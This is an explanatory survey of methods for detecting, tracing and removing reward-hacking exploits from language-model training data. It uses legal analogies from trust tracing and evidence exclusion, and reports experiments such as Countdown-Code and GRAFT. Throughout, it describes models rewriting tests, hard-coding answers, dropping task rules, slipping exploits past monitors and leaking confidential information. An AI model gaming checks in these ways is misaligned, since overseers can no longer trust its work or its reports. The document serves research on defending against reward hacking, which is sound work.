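Khalifa and colleagues recommend cleaning the data where possible, because a developer has to check it only once. Penalties require checking every attempt in reinforcement learning, although comparing the files was enough here. Both checks are less reliable in ordinary software work than in arithmetic, where a program can verify an answer exactly, because hidden tests and judge models would let some exploits through.

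The definition of an exploit could also leave some cheating attempts in the dataset that was meant to be clean. An attempt that rewrites the test *and* solves the puzzle earns both rewards, so this filter would keep it. Such attempts helped exploits become dominant in Wong and colleagues' experiments with perfect screening. They were probably rare here, since o4-mini mostly cheated when it had no solution.

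### Honest answers from a prompt that encouraged exploits

A 2025 experiment found that a model can learn to exploit tests even when its training dataset contains no exploits. The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass every test, even if this meant writing special cases for the incorrect ones. With this prompt, 28 percent of its solutions were exploits.

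To build an honest dataset, the experimenters then sampled ten solutions per problem, selected ones that a judge model rated honest, and filtered out any remaining exploits. They also inspected the examples by hand and found two or three special-cased programs that the judge had missed. The final dataset had 146 examples, each with the model's reasoning and an honest program.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples in two ways, using the same answers but either keeping or removing the leading prompt. Training with the prompt made the model less likely to exploit the tests, while training without it made the model exploit them on new problems of the same kind significantly more often than before training.

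The reasoning is the likely cause. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20 percent. In one example, it considered adding a condition to satisfy the incorrect tests but implemented the correct logic instead. Training without the leading prompt teaches the model to have such thoughts unprompted, rather than in response to the prompt, and it may then act on them.

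Another possible explanation is that the answers contained hidden patterns that only a model of the same origin could pick up. To test this, the experimenters trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Training without the leading prompt increased exploitation in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often exploited the tests before training. In every model, though, it led to more exploits than training with the prompt. Because the result carried over to other models, hidden patterns can't fully explain it, although they may have strengthened the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

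One of several objections from readers was that the changed prompt makes the result unsurprising, because developers already use this method to make a model behave as if it had received a helpful instruction. The experimenters accepted the comparison and agreed that a more innocent training prompt should push the model toward exploits, but they had not expected this push to outweigh the effect of a dataset in which every final answer was honest.

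Another reader criticized the finding that training on honest answers without the leading prompt produced nearly as much exploitation as ordinary training on exploits. The ordinary training kept the prompt, so that model could have learned to cheat only when told to. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the main comparison, which used the same honest answers and changed only the prompt.

One reader suspected that the judge had overlooked some exploits. The experimenters replied that the dataset was small enough that they could read much of it themselves. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where identifying the exploit didn't require a judge.

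Other readers asked for versions of the experiment that used only the programs or rewritten reasoning as training data. The experimenters agreed that both would be valuable but had not run them. The evidence therefore suggests that the reasoning is the cause but doesn't isolate its effect, and it comes from only one kind of programming task. The experimenters also said that this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models exploit tests today.

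### Conditions of generation as a source of taint

The honest examples in that experiment would pass the outcome, conduct and counterfactual tests, because their programs are correct and gained nothing from an exploit. To catch them, a developer also has to consider how each example was generated. An example is suspect if the model produced it under a prompt that encouraged exploits and the training data omits that prompt.

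Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found a similar effect in agents' actions, without any written reasoning. Dixit had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate about 1,000 trajectories in which an agent sometimes harmed others, for example by stopping another agent's process. Gemini then removed every harmful action from a copy of the dataset. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each version and tested it in a scenario where it could leak confidential information.

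| Training data | Rate of leaking |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Trajectories generated as harmless | 15.5% |
| Harmful trajectories with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful trajectories, unfiltered | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference, while generating harmless trajectories from the start reduced the leaking considerably. Something in the remaining actions evidently caused the leaking, perhaps the choice of tools or their order, but Dixit didn't determine what. The leaking rates come from 1,000 samples of a single test prompt, and none of the trained models schemed in a separate set of scenarios. The result is a good reason to distrust this kind of filtering, but it can't be used to estimate the danger in general.

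For years, developers have changed prompts between generation and training. When GPT-J got a question wrong, Zelikman and colleagues showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the answer from the prompt and trained the model as if it had found the answer itself. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that trying this with larger models produced substantially more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning.

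American criminal courts also consider how evidence was obtained. They generally exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search, and often further evidence that the search led to, even if it is accurate. But prosecutors can use the same facts if the police also learned them from an independent, lawful source. The equivalent for training data is to discard the honest program written under the leading prompt and have the model solve the problem again under a neutral one.

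Courts exclude reliable evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, whereas a developer excludes a program that contains no exploit because training on it may make the model worse. The developer can instead keep the program if the leading prompt stays in the training example. In the 2025 experiment, keeping the prompt made exploits less common. Either way, the developer needs a record of the prompt that produced each example.

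### Forecasting what new data will teach

The filters described so far assess an example by its contents or history. *Modification-considering value learning* instead estimates how the example would change the policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) developed it in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* for agents that learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. Each entry, called a transition, records a situation, an action, the reward and the situation that followed. The method uses its estimate to determine whether a new transition may enter the buffer.

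1. A reward model, trained on earlier transitions, predicts the reward. If the prediction is close to the real reward, the transition enters without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the system makes two copies of the agent. It trains one on the existing buffer and the other on the buffer plus the new transition, for the same number of steps.
3. It simulates both resulting policies and scores them by the agent's current standards, which stay fixed during the comparison.
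4. The transition enters the buffer if the policy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If not, the system discards the transition and resets the environment.

The score for one simulated run is

$$\hat{G} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R_\psi(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n, a_n)$$

where $R_\psi$ is the predicted reward for an action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $Q_\theta$ is the predicted value of everything after step $n$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

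In one test, an agent earns points for moving a box upward. A faulty tile gives five extra points, but an agent that keeps returning to it moves the box down. A copy of the agent that learns from the tile's reward starts returning to the tile. The current reward model was not trained on the extra points, so it scores this policy below the one that moves the box up, and the system rejects the transition. In a version where the tile doesn't interfere with moving the box, the system accepts the same bonus.

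Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds when each policy's score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true expected return. The system admits a transition only if the policy with it scores at least as high as the policy without it. The first score may be too high by up to $\varepsilon$ and the second too low by up to $\varepsilon$, so admitting a transition can lower the true return by at most $2\varepsilon$. By the same reasoning, the system never rejects a transition that would improve the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so it doesn't rule out a series of small losses.

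The scores can be accurate only if the agent starts with data free of exploits. Otherwise, the reward model learns to score exploits highly, and more of them pass the filter. Without clean starting data, the method did no better than ordinary training in the box task. Opryshko and colleagues obtained clean data from versions of the tasks without the loophole, or from random actions that were unlikely to trigger it.

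With that data, the method roughly matched training on the true reward in four grid games and three simulated robot tasks. Much of the benefit came from the clean data, since freezing the initial reward model and admitting every transition worked as well in five of the seven tasks. In another task, a game where a supervisor is sometimes absent, the frozen model led to reward hacking but the full method didn't.

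Rejecting suspect transitions also worked better than keeping them with a large negative reward. The stored penalties made the copies less likely to learn the exploit during the forecast, so comparing them no longer showed what the agent would learn from a new transition.

This approach could in principle catch the honest-looking examples from the 2025 experiment, because it measures their effect on the policy. But Opryshko and colleagues tested it only on small agents, where it made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. Training two copies of a large language model for every suspicious example would cost far too much, so a developer would have to compare whole batches instead.

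The forecast would also have to cover enough training. In Opryshko and colleagues' tests, a forecast of a single training step didn't reliably prevent exploits, because the policy had barely changed. In Countdown-Code, the models still cheated on almost no puzzles after fine-tuning on the contaminated data, so a forecast that stopped there would probably have let the exploits through. The data's effect on cheating appeared only during the reinforcement learning that followed.

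## Following taint through successive datasets and models

Khalifa and colleagues could clean their dataset because they identified the exploits before fine-tuning. A developer who discovers an exploit months later may already have trained a model on it, and that model may have generated training data for other models. The developer must then determine which later datasets and models the exploit affected, and how much.

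English law distinguishes following an asset as it changes hands from tracing what it has turned into. A developer can follow an exploit copied into another dataset with little more than a text search. But once a model has learned from the exploit and written something new, the developer has to trace it, and by then its effects have mixed with those of honest work.

### Money from different sources in one account

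Courts face the same difficulty when a wrongdoer mixes other people's money with his own in one account. In *Re Hallett's Estate* (1880), Hallett, a solicitor, sold bonds worth £2,145 that he held for a client and put the proceeds in his own bank account. He went on using the account, which held £3,000 when he died. The trial judge assumed that the first money paid in was the first paid out, which meant that much of the client's money had gone. The Court of Appeal instead presumed that Hallett had spent his own money first, because he had a right to spend it. The client could therefore claim the full £2,145 from what was left.

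That presumption would have helped the wrongdoer in *Re Oatway* (1903). A trustee mixed £3,000 of trust money with £4,000 of his own, bought shares for £2,137, and then wasted the rest. If the court had presumed that he spent his own money first, the shares would have been his and the trust would have had nothing. The court instead let the beneficiaries claim the shares, which had sold for £2,475. In both *Hallett* and *Oatway*, the courts resolved the uncertainty against the person who had caused it by mixing the money.

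*Roscoe v Winder* (1915) limits how far money can be traced through an account. A businessman collected about £455 that he had agreed to hand over to a company, but he paid it into his own account and spent the balance down to about £25. He later paid in more of his own money, and the balance was £358 when he died. The company could claim only £25, because the rest of its money had left the account before the new money arrived.

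A presumption against the wrongdoer doesn't help when all the money in an account came from innocent people. The default rule for bank accounts, from *Clayton's Case* (1816), is first in, first out. If Ann's £100 goes in before Ben's £100 and a fraudster then spends £100, the whole loss falls on Ann. In *Barlow Clowes* (1991), a case about investors in a failed investment firm, the Court of Appeal thought this would be unjust and shared the loss in proportion to what each person had put in, which would give Ann and Ben £50 each. The judges also considered recalculating every investor's share after each transaction, but rejected this as too complicated.

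A contaminated dataset is more like the investors' fund than Hallett's account. Because the model that wrote the examples has no property to lose, treating every doubtful example as tainted would penalize the legitimate examples beside it instead.

### Data is not used up

All these rules depend on money leaving an account when it is spent. Training doesn't use up an example, so one exploit copied into ten datasets can have its full effect in each. Taint can also grow, because a model that learns from a hundred exploits can write thousands of new ones, whereas Hallett's account could never hold more than £2,145 of his client's bond money.

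The comparison with tracing fails mainly because a court can start from a fixed sum and ask where it went, while a developer can't assume that the amounts of taint found in different places will add up to the original amount.

Copying also makes some of the developer's decisions easier. The Barlow Clowes investors were competing for a limited fund, whereas removing an exploit from one dataset takes nothing from another. The developer can keep a copy of the exploit outside the training data, for example to train monitors.

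The rule in Roscoe still applies in one case, when a developer returns to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the contamination and trains it only on clean data. The inherited taint is then zero, so any exploits that appear later must have a new source. Training the contaminated model further on clean data isn't equivalent, because its parameters may still hold some of what it learned from the exploits.

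### What to record

Tracing is much easier with a good record. Bitcoin's public ledger lists every transaction, and *Tendrils of Crime* (Ahmed-Rengers, Shumailov and Anderson, 2019) used it to follow stolen coins forward from a theft, or backward from a wallet to the point where each coin was created. Training data has no such ledger unless the developer keeps one. A *provenance record* for each example would need roughly the following entries.

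| Entry | What it should contain | What it lets a developer check |
|---|---|---|
| Generating model | The exact checkpoint and the training run it came from | Whether the model had already learned an exploit |
| Prompt | The prompt that produced the text, and the one used in training | Whether the developer removed a prompt that encouraged exploits |
| Environment | The version, including test files and permissions | Whether a loophole discovered later was open at the time |
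| Grader | The version, the original score and any deduction, kept separate | Whether a repaired grader would give the same score |
| Flags | Each monitor's version, score and threshold, and any human verdict | How strong the evidence of an exploit was |
| Parent data | The datasets that trained the generating model, and any examples it saw or rewrote | Which later data depends on a tainted example |
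| Full text | The whole trajectory | Whether the attempt contains an exploit nobody knew about then |

Developers sometimes leave out the last entry to save space. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes an experiment on tracing a behaviour to its source. Its training logs stored only hashes, short codes that can confirm that two texts match but can't be turned back into text, so Nautiyal had to study newly generated attempts instead of those that had trained the model. In the same project, one training run silently resumed from an interrupted one and mixed the checkpoints and labels of both. A check for leftover checkpoints and the expected number of attempts revealed the problem, which a basic check that the model had trained had missed.

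Taint records can become very large. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues tracked 56 kinds of taint through Bitcoin and produced about 450 gigabytes of data. A developer would also want to track different exploits separately, because a loophole in one grader may matter for only some later uses of the data.

### Four ways to pass taint along

A record shows which data came from which, but the developer still needs a rule for how much taint a new dataset or model inherits. At least four rules are possible.

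Under the *any-ancestor rule*, anything with a tainted ancestor is wholly tainted. Bitcoin researchers call this the poison method. If a wallet contains three stolen coins and seven newly mined ones, every coin spent from it counts as stolen.

Under the *proportionate rule*, which they call the haircut method, each coin from that wallet counts as 30 percent stolen. Applied to training, a model's taint is the average taint of the examples that trained it:

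$$t(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t(x_i)$$

Here $t(x_i)$ is 1 if $x_i$ is an exploit, 0 if it is clean, and otherwise the taint of the model that wrote it.

A *threshold rule* uses the same share but ignores it below some level, such as 1 percent.

The *influence rule* disregards ancestry and measures what the tainted data did. The developer repeats the training without that data and compares the results:

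$$I = E(M) - E(M')$$

where $E$ is the rate at which a model uses exploits, $M$ is the model in question, and $M'$ is a twin whose whole history is the same except that the tainted data is missing.

Bitcoin tracing shows how widely the poison and haircut methods can spread taint. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues applied them to a couple of large thefts from 2014 and found that by 2017 more than 90 percent of active wallets were tainted. *Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft* (2019) describes the haircut method as more practical than the poison method, but still unsuitable for tracking because it marks so many transactions. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues preferred first in, first out, which they took from Clayton's Case, because it keeps the number of tainted coins constant. That works for Bitcoin because each payment uses up particular coins, but a model's answer doesn't use up particular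 training examples, so there is no order in which to count them out.

### Three generations from 1.2 percent

Suppose a developer fine-tunes model A on 10,000 attempts and then trains it with reinforcement learning. Model A writes half of a second dataset of 10,000 attempts, and the other half comes from a clean source. The developer trains model B on this dataset in the same way, then has B write half of a third dataset for model C. All three models start from the same clean base model. An audit later finds that 120 of the first 10,000 attempts, or 1.2 percent, were exploits. No one has audited the other datasets.

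In Countdown-Code, that level of contamination led some models to cheat on more than 96 percent of puzzles after reinforcement learning and had almost no effect on others. The table therefore shows measured influence for two possible histories, one where A, B and C all respond like the most affected models and one where they all respond like the least affected.

| Model | Any ancestor | Proportionate share | Threshold of 1% | Influence, if exploits spread | Influence, if they don't |
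|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tainted | 1.2% | Tainted | About 96 points | About 0 |
| B | Tainted | 0.6% | Clean | About 96 points | About 0 |
| C | Tainted | 0.3% | Clean | About 96 points | About 0 |

The any-ancestor rule marks all three models and everything they wrote as tainted, even if none of them cheats. Ignoring the models and counting only the examples in their prompts would slow the spread of taint slightly. Suppose each new attempt comes from a prompt with ten examples drawn at random from the previous dataset. If a share $t$ of that dataset is tainted, the tainted share of the next dataset is $1-(1-t)^{10}$. Starting from 1.2 percent, the share rises to 11 percent, then 70 percent, and then more than 99.99 percent.

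The proportionate rule has the opposite fault. If the exploits spread, about 4,800 of the 5,000 attempts that A contributes to the second dataset are exploits, but the rule gives B a taint of only 0.6 percent. Acting on that figure would achieve nothing, because reducing the weight of each of A's attempts by 1.2 percent would leave the ratio of exploits to honest work among them unchanged. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues describe a similar result for Bitcoin, where a proportionate claim on widely scattered stolen coins would amount to a small tax on every user.

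A threshold simplifies the developer's decision but doesn't correct the share it relies on. It is also easy to get around, since adding clean data lowers the share without removing any exploits. Rounding at each step can overstate the taint or erase it. If model A is over the threshold and the developer treats all its output as tainted, half of the second dataset is tainted and B fails too. If A is just under the threshold and the developer records it as clean, the taint permanently disappears from the record. The developer should therefore keep the unrounded share and use the threshold only to decide when to investigate.

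In *Foskett v McKeown* (2000), the House of Lords had to choose between dividing a payout by what each party had contributed and dividing it by what each contribution had caused. A man named Murphy had used £20,440 of other people's money to pay premiums on his life insurance, and the insurer paid out more than £1 million after his death. According to i-law, the people whose money he took claimed 40 percent of the payout because they had funded two of the five premiums, while his children offered only the £20,440. The majority allowed the proportionate claim. Lord Hope dissented because Murphy's own first premium had already fixed the amount of the payout, so the later premiums had not produced any of the profit.

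Lord Hope's argument is an influence test, which seems the better guide for training. Property law can divide a payout by contribution because the claimants own what they contributed. A developer wants to know what a model learned, and of the rules in the table, only the influence rule distinguishes a harmless history from a disastrous one. Applying it requires training three twin models, so a practical compromise is to list everything with a tainted ancestor and then measure influence for the models and datasets that matter most.

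### Influence within one round of training

Developers would prefer to estimate influence without training twins. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) describes the ideal result, in which each training example gets a number and the numbers add up to the whole change in the objective $J$:

$$J(\theta_T) = J(\theta_0) + \sum_i \text{Influence}(z_i)$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_T$ are the parameters before and after training.

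Following taint is harder in reinforcement learning than in ordinary fine-tuning because the policy generates its own training data. Training on an exploit changes the policy, the changed policy generates different attempts, and training on those changes it again. No simple derivative passes through the random sampling, and *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) warns that errors in estimates that ignore this loop could grow exponentially from round to round.

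They avoid the problem by considering one round at a time. Within a round, the data is already fixed. For a small update, the change in any quantity $f$ is approximately the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients, so they score record $i$ as

$$I_i = \nabla f \cdot \nabla L_i$$

where $\nabla f$ is the direction of parameter change that would raise $f$, and $\nabla L_i$ is the direction in which record $i$ pushes the policy. A positive score means that the record helps and a negative score that it harms. For $f$, they use an estimate of how well the policy performs, based on the actions and advantages in the same round's data.

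Their algorithm, iterative influence-based filtering, adds this score to PPO:

1. The policy collects a new set of records.
2. The algorithm computes $\nabla f$ from the whole set and then a score for each record.
3. It discards a chosen fraction of the records with negative scores, starting with the lowest.
4. It updates the policy on the remaining records, and the improved policy collects the next set.

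In six games and control tasks, training with filtering reached the performance of ordinary PPO in 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds. Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text. Filtering removed about half the records and needed fewer than half as many rounds, so the total running time fell to about a quarter. In the games and control tasks, dropping records at random gave worse results than ordinary training. Discarding every record with a negative score often did worse than discarding only some, probably because the influences of separate records don't simply add together.

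The most harmful records usually had inaccurate advantages. In one navigation game, the agent moved away from the goal, but the algorithm recorded the move as better than average. A successful exploit has a similarly inaccurate advantage.

But this version of the method would probably not remove exploits. In the navigation game, the rewards were correct and only the estimates were noisy, so most of the errors cancelled out when the method combined the records. With an exploit, the reward is wrong, and every successful exploit pushes the model in much the same direction. In the group of eight, the three exploits would supply most of the combined push that defines "better", so they would score well when measured against it.

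In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) use a target that doesn't depend on the reward. They compute $\nabla f$ from a set of worked solutions that people prefer, about a tenth the size of the training data. They discard attempts with negative scores and give higher-scoring ones more weight. They tested the method on five models with one to eight billion parameters, and it significantly outperformed the alternatives in 36 of 45 settings.

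Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o examine the reasoning in mathematics attempts with correct answers. GPT-4o's labels matched human ones on 93 of 100 attempts. Attempts with negative scores more often contained wrong steps, nonsense, or missing calculations, but the filter also kept some attempts with these faults. These results don't cover deliberate tampering, which may be harder to catch. If an agent writes forty lines of sound code and one line that disables a test, most of the attempt's gradient comes from the sound code and could closely match the gradient of the trusted solutions.

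Even an accurate score would cover only one round. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so the scores can't show what the policy would have become without a record. They developed the method for PPO with a simple optimizer and suggest extending it to GRPO. The scores also become mostly noise as training converges, so they are least useful if the audit comes late.

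### Checking scores against retraining

Nautiyal tested influence scores in GRPO by planting a behaviour with a known cause. A short round of fine-tuning first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to associate the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, the model then received a bonus for some of its attempts that answered "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A good attribution method should pick out the attempts that earned the bonus.

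Several standard methods seemed to find the attempts that taught the model the behaviour, at 4.1 to 4.9 times the rate of chance. But ranking attempts by the size of their gradients, without reference to the behaviour, worked about as well, and matched or beat the best method in two of three training runs. The bonus made rewards within a group differ, which GRPO needs to learn. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned something, but hadn't identified which attempts taught it the behaviour.

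Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each attempt and corrected for fluency, because by then attempts with the planted word scored as more fluent under the trained model than those without it. The results varied between runs. For one checkpoint, the main method scored 0.624, where 0.5 is chance. On a fresh set of attempts from the same checkpoint, it scored 0.526, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

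Retraining was much more reliable. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the attempts that earned the bonus reduced the planted behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing an equal number of random attempts changed nothing. Nautiyal's study involved one small model and one artificial behaviour. It also found a more consistent signal in the gradients of the planted word itself, so methods that score short passages may do better. For now, it is reasonable to use influence scores to choose which data to leave out of a retraining test, but they can't replace the test.

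A developer could run the test on a smaller model to save money. But the models in Countdown-Code differed, so finding that a small model was unaffected by the exploits wouldn't show that a larger one was unaffected too.

### Where to stop

In law, a claim to stolen trust money generally ends when the property reaches a *good-faith purchaser*, someone who paid for it without notice of the wrong. What the recipient knew can therefore decide the case. In *El Ajou v Dollar Land Holdings* (1993), the victim of a share fraud traced his money across several countries into a London property development. The trial judge rejected his claim because the company that held the development hadn't known about the fraud, but the Court of Appeal decided that it had known enough.

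A developer who downloads a public dataset without knowing that it contains exploits is innocent in the same way. That may affect who should pay for the repair, but it doesn't change what a model learns from the data, so the developer should still stop using it. A court protects the purchaser because taking the property back would make an innocent person bear the loss, but leaving the exploits in would harm the innocent developer too. Publishing provenance records with a dataset would give later users the notice they need.

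*Change of position* protects an innocent recipient who has acted on a payment in a way that would make repayment unjust. The counterpart in AI training is a developer who has built products on a model before learning that it was tainted. The cost of retraining can be a good reason to contain the problem instead of deleting the whole model, but the model may keep using exploits in the meantime.

The exceptions for illegally obtained evidence are more useful because they concern the causal link between the illegal act and the discovery of the evidence. The US Supreme Court lists three in *Utah v. Strieff*: independent source, inevitable discovery and attenuation.

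The *independent source* exception covers facts that the police also learned lawfully. For an attempt that a flawed grader approved, the natural counterpart is to have an independent grader check it without seeing the original score. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court said that a later search with a warrant isn't independent if what officers saw during an illegal entry prompted them to seek the warrant or influenced the magistrate who issued it. A second grader can fail in similar ways. It may share the first one's weaknesses, as the judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments did. It may also approve a correct program without noticing that the reasoning beside it is full of plans to satisfy the tests. Having a clean model solve the task again, with a different grader, avoids reusing the original text or score.

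The *inevitable discovery* rule allows evidence that the police would have found anyway. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), the Supreme Court reasoned that excluding evidence should cancel whatever the police gained by acting improperly, without making them worse off than lawful conduct would have. A developer could apply this reasoning to honest work by a tainted model. If the model's clean twin solves the same problem about as often, the earlier exploit probably contributed little to the solution. This reasoning doesn't justify giving credit to an exploit itself, because training would still reinforce the exploit's text, regardless of what the twin could have written instead.

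The *attenuation* exception applies when the link between the illegal act and the evidence is weak enough. In *Strieff*, the police stopped a man without reasonable suspicion, discovered a valid warrant for his arrest, and charged him with drug possession. Willamette Law Online's *Utah v. Strieff* (2016) lists the three factors the Court weighed: how much time had passed, whether anything had intervened, and how purposeful and flagrant the misconduct was. The short time favoured excluding the evidence, but the Court decided that the exception applied.

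Of these factors, an intervening event applies best to AI training. Restarting from a clean checkpoint breaks the causal link, and a thorough independent check can weaken it. Flagrancy matters less than in court, because an accidental exploit can teach a model as much as a deliberate one. The passage of time is a poor guide, since the contamination in Countdown-Code had its main effect only after a further stage of training.

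## Containing or removing taint in a trained model

Restarting from a clean checkpoint removes the influence of an old exploit, but it also discards everything the model has learned since that checkpoint. A developer who expects exploits can instead use *gradient routing*, which lets the model learn them only in parameters that are easy to delete later. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this technique to reinforcement learning in a method called GRAFT.

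### Two sets of new parameters

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of parameters to every layer, one to keep and one to throw away. In Qwen3-8B, the two sets together amount to about 0.7 percent of the model.

1. The policy attempts each task with both sets switched on. The grader scores the attempts as usual, and the monitor doesn't change any reward.
2. The algorithm computes each attempt's advantage against the average reward of the *unflagged* attempts.
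3. An unflagged attempt updates both sets. A flagged attempt updates only the disposable set, at twice the normal strength.
4. In the same run, the policy also trains in a second environment that has no loophole, with only the retained set switched on. This *anchor training* gives the model practice in the form that the developer will release.
5. At the end, the developer deletes the disposable set.

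The advantage in the second step is

$$\hat{a}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_j : j \text{ unflagged})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If the monitor flags all three exploits in the group of eight, the unflagged mean is 0.4, while the standard deviation of the whole group is still 0.484.

| Attempts | Advantage | Effect on the retained set | Effect on the disposable set |
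|---|---|---|---|
| 2 honest passes | +1.24 | Normal | Normal |
| 3 flagged exploits | +1.24 | None | Double |
| 3 honest failures | −0.83 | Normal | Normal |

If the baseline were the ordinary mean of 0.625, the advantages of the five honest attempts would add up to −2.3, so training would mostly teach the retained set what to avoid. With the new baseline they add up to zero, and the retained set gets almost the same update as it would under screening.

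Unlike screening, GRAFT lets exploits earn their full reward, so the policy gains nothing by switching to exploits that the monitor misses. The doubling serves the same purpose. Without it, a flagged attempt would change the policy only about half as much as an unflagged one, which would act as a mild penalty for being flagged.

### How well the deletion works

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle with an editable test. Their monitor caught every case where the model rewrote the test to pass automatically, but no other exploits. It missed cases where the model removed the rule against reusing numbers or swapped in an easier puzzle.

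| Qwen3-8B | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| After training with a penalty for flagged attempts | About 26%, by removing the rule on numbers |
| GRAFT without routing (both sets learn from every attempt) | About 22% |
| GRAFT before deletion | Up to 38%, by rewriting the test |
| GRAFT after deletion | 1.6% |

A developer with this monitor would have thought the penalty a complete success, because the flagged exploits disappeared. With GRAFT, the kinds of exploit it didn't flag never became common. Ward and colleagues report an improvement of roughly 16 percentage points in solving puzzles without a loophole, but the rates in their appendix, 60.2 percent before and 79.2 percent after, differ by 19 points.

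Deleting the disposable set also reduced exploits on programming problems with visible tests. The policy had practised similar problems in anchor training, but without a loophole. When the problems had a loophole, the full model hard-coded answers or tampered with the tests in 39.6 percent of attempts. After the deletion, the rate was 9.9 percent, slightly below the 11.5 percent the model started with. But when Ward and colleagues closed the loophole on half of the puzzles, inoculation prompting did just as well as GRAFT.

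They also trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, in six simple environments. In one, the model answers questions such as the colour of a banana. A correct answer earns 1 point, and each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" earns another 0.1. The monitor flags all of these words except "indeed". A penalty taught the model to say "indeed" all the time. In all six environments, both penalties and screening led mainly to exploits that the monitor couldn't detect. GRAFT had the lowest exploit rates and still improved on the original model's task performance, though often by less than a penalty did.

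These results depend partly on which exploits the monitor detects. In the addition environment, the monitor flagged only "indeed". When Ward and colleagues switched it to the other three words, the GRAFT model used exploits about 60 percent of the time. Leaving out anchor training reduced task performance almost to zero in two environments but made no significant difference on Countdown-Code.

The largest test used supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B. Half of the training trajectories were exploits, and the experimenters labeled a fifth of those. They then gave the models 99 new tasks and prompted them to look for ways around the intended solution. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30 percent of tasks. The filtered-data model solved about as many tasks honestly as the GRAFT model. Without the prompt,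 most methods, including GRAFT, had exploit rates below about 5 percent, which were too close together to rank on so few tasks. Each method had only one training run. Ward and colleagues add that ignoring the prompt isn't necessarily good, because it means not following instructions.

It is less clear why GRAFT also suppresses exploits that the monitor misses, since those also update the retained set. A policy that already earns a high reward from flagged exploits gains little from discovering others, which probably explains the Countdown-Code result. That can't explain the fine-tuning result, where the training data was fixed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the disposable set may already make unflagged exploits likely, so that they cause smaller updates, or that it may absorb most of each update. They have little evidence for either explanation.

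GRAFT requires modest extra computation. An update takes about as much computation as ordinary training with the same number of added parameters, and each Qwen3-8B run took two to four hours on one GPU. In some of the small environments, however, the released version stopped cheating only after the reward had levelled off, so training had to continue longer. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most eight billion parameters, tasks with a single response, and monitors that were simple rules rather than language models. Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often a developer would need GRAFT.

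### Disputed money in a separate account

GRAFT avoids a tracing problem by keeping the disputed credit separate from the start. A solicitor who holds money that two people claim can likewise keep it in a separate account until someone settles the dispute. If Hallett had done this with the proceeds of his client's bonds, the Court of Appeal wouldn't have needed a presumption about whose money he spent first.

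The separation is less clean than with money. Unflagged attempts update both sets, so deleting the disposable set also removes some honest skill. In four variations on the programming tasks, the deletion lowered performance by 3 to 7 points.

Money in a separate account also doesn't affect the solicitor's other business, whereas the disposable set influences everything the policy tries during training. In one version of a sorting task, the policy used the exploit on every attempt, so the retained set had no honest successes to learn from. A penalty worked slightly better there because it gave the policy an incentive to attempt the task honestly.

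Finally, the developer has to open the account before the money arrives. GRAFT can't separate exploits that the original model has already learned.

### Confining updates to trusted directions

Unlike GRAFT, which needs a monitor that catches at least some exploits, trusted-direction projection needs only some clean data. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* after comparing a clean training run with one that learned an exploit. They measured the main direction in which training had changed each weight matrix (a table of the model's parameters) by step 20 and by step 80. In the clean run, the two directions had an average similarity of around 0.8, where 1 means identical. In the run that learned the exploit, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and similarity in some layers fell below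 0.1.

The method tries to prevent this drift:

1. The developer fine-tunes the model for a small number of steps on clean examples.
2. A singular value decomposition splits the resulting change in each weight matrix into separate directions, ordered by size. The developer keeps the largest $K$ of them.
3. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm projects every gradient $G$ onto those directions and discards the rest:

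$$G^{\parallel} = U \Lambda U^{\top} G$$

The columns of $U$ are the $K$ trusted directions, and $\Lambda$ weights each by its share of their total size. With $K = 1$, training can change a matrix's output along only one direction, but it can still affect which inputs produce that change.

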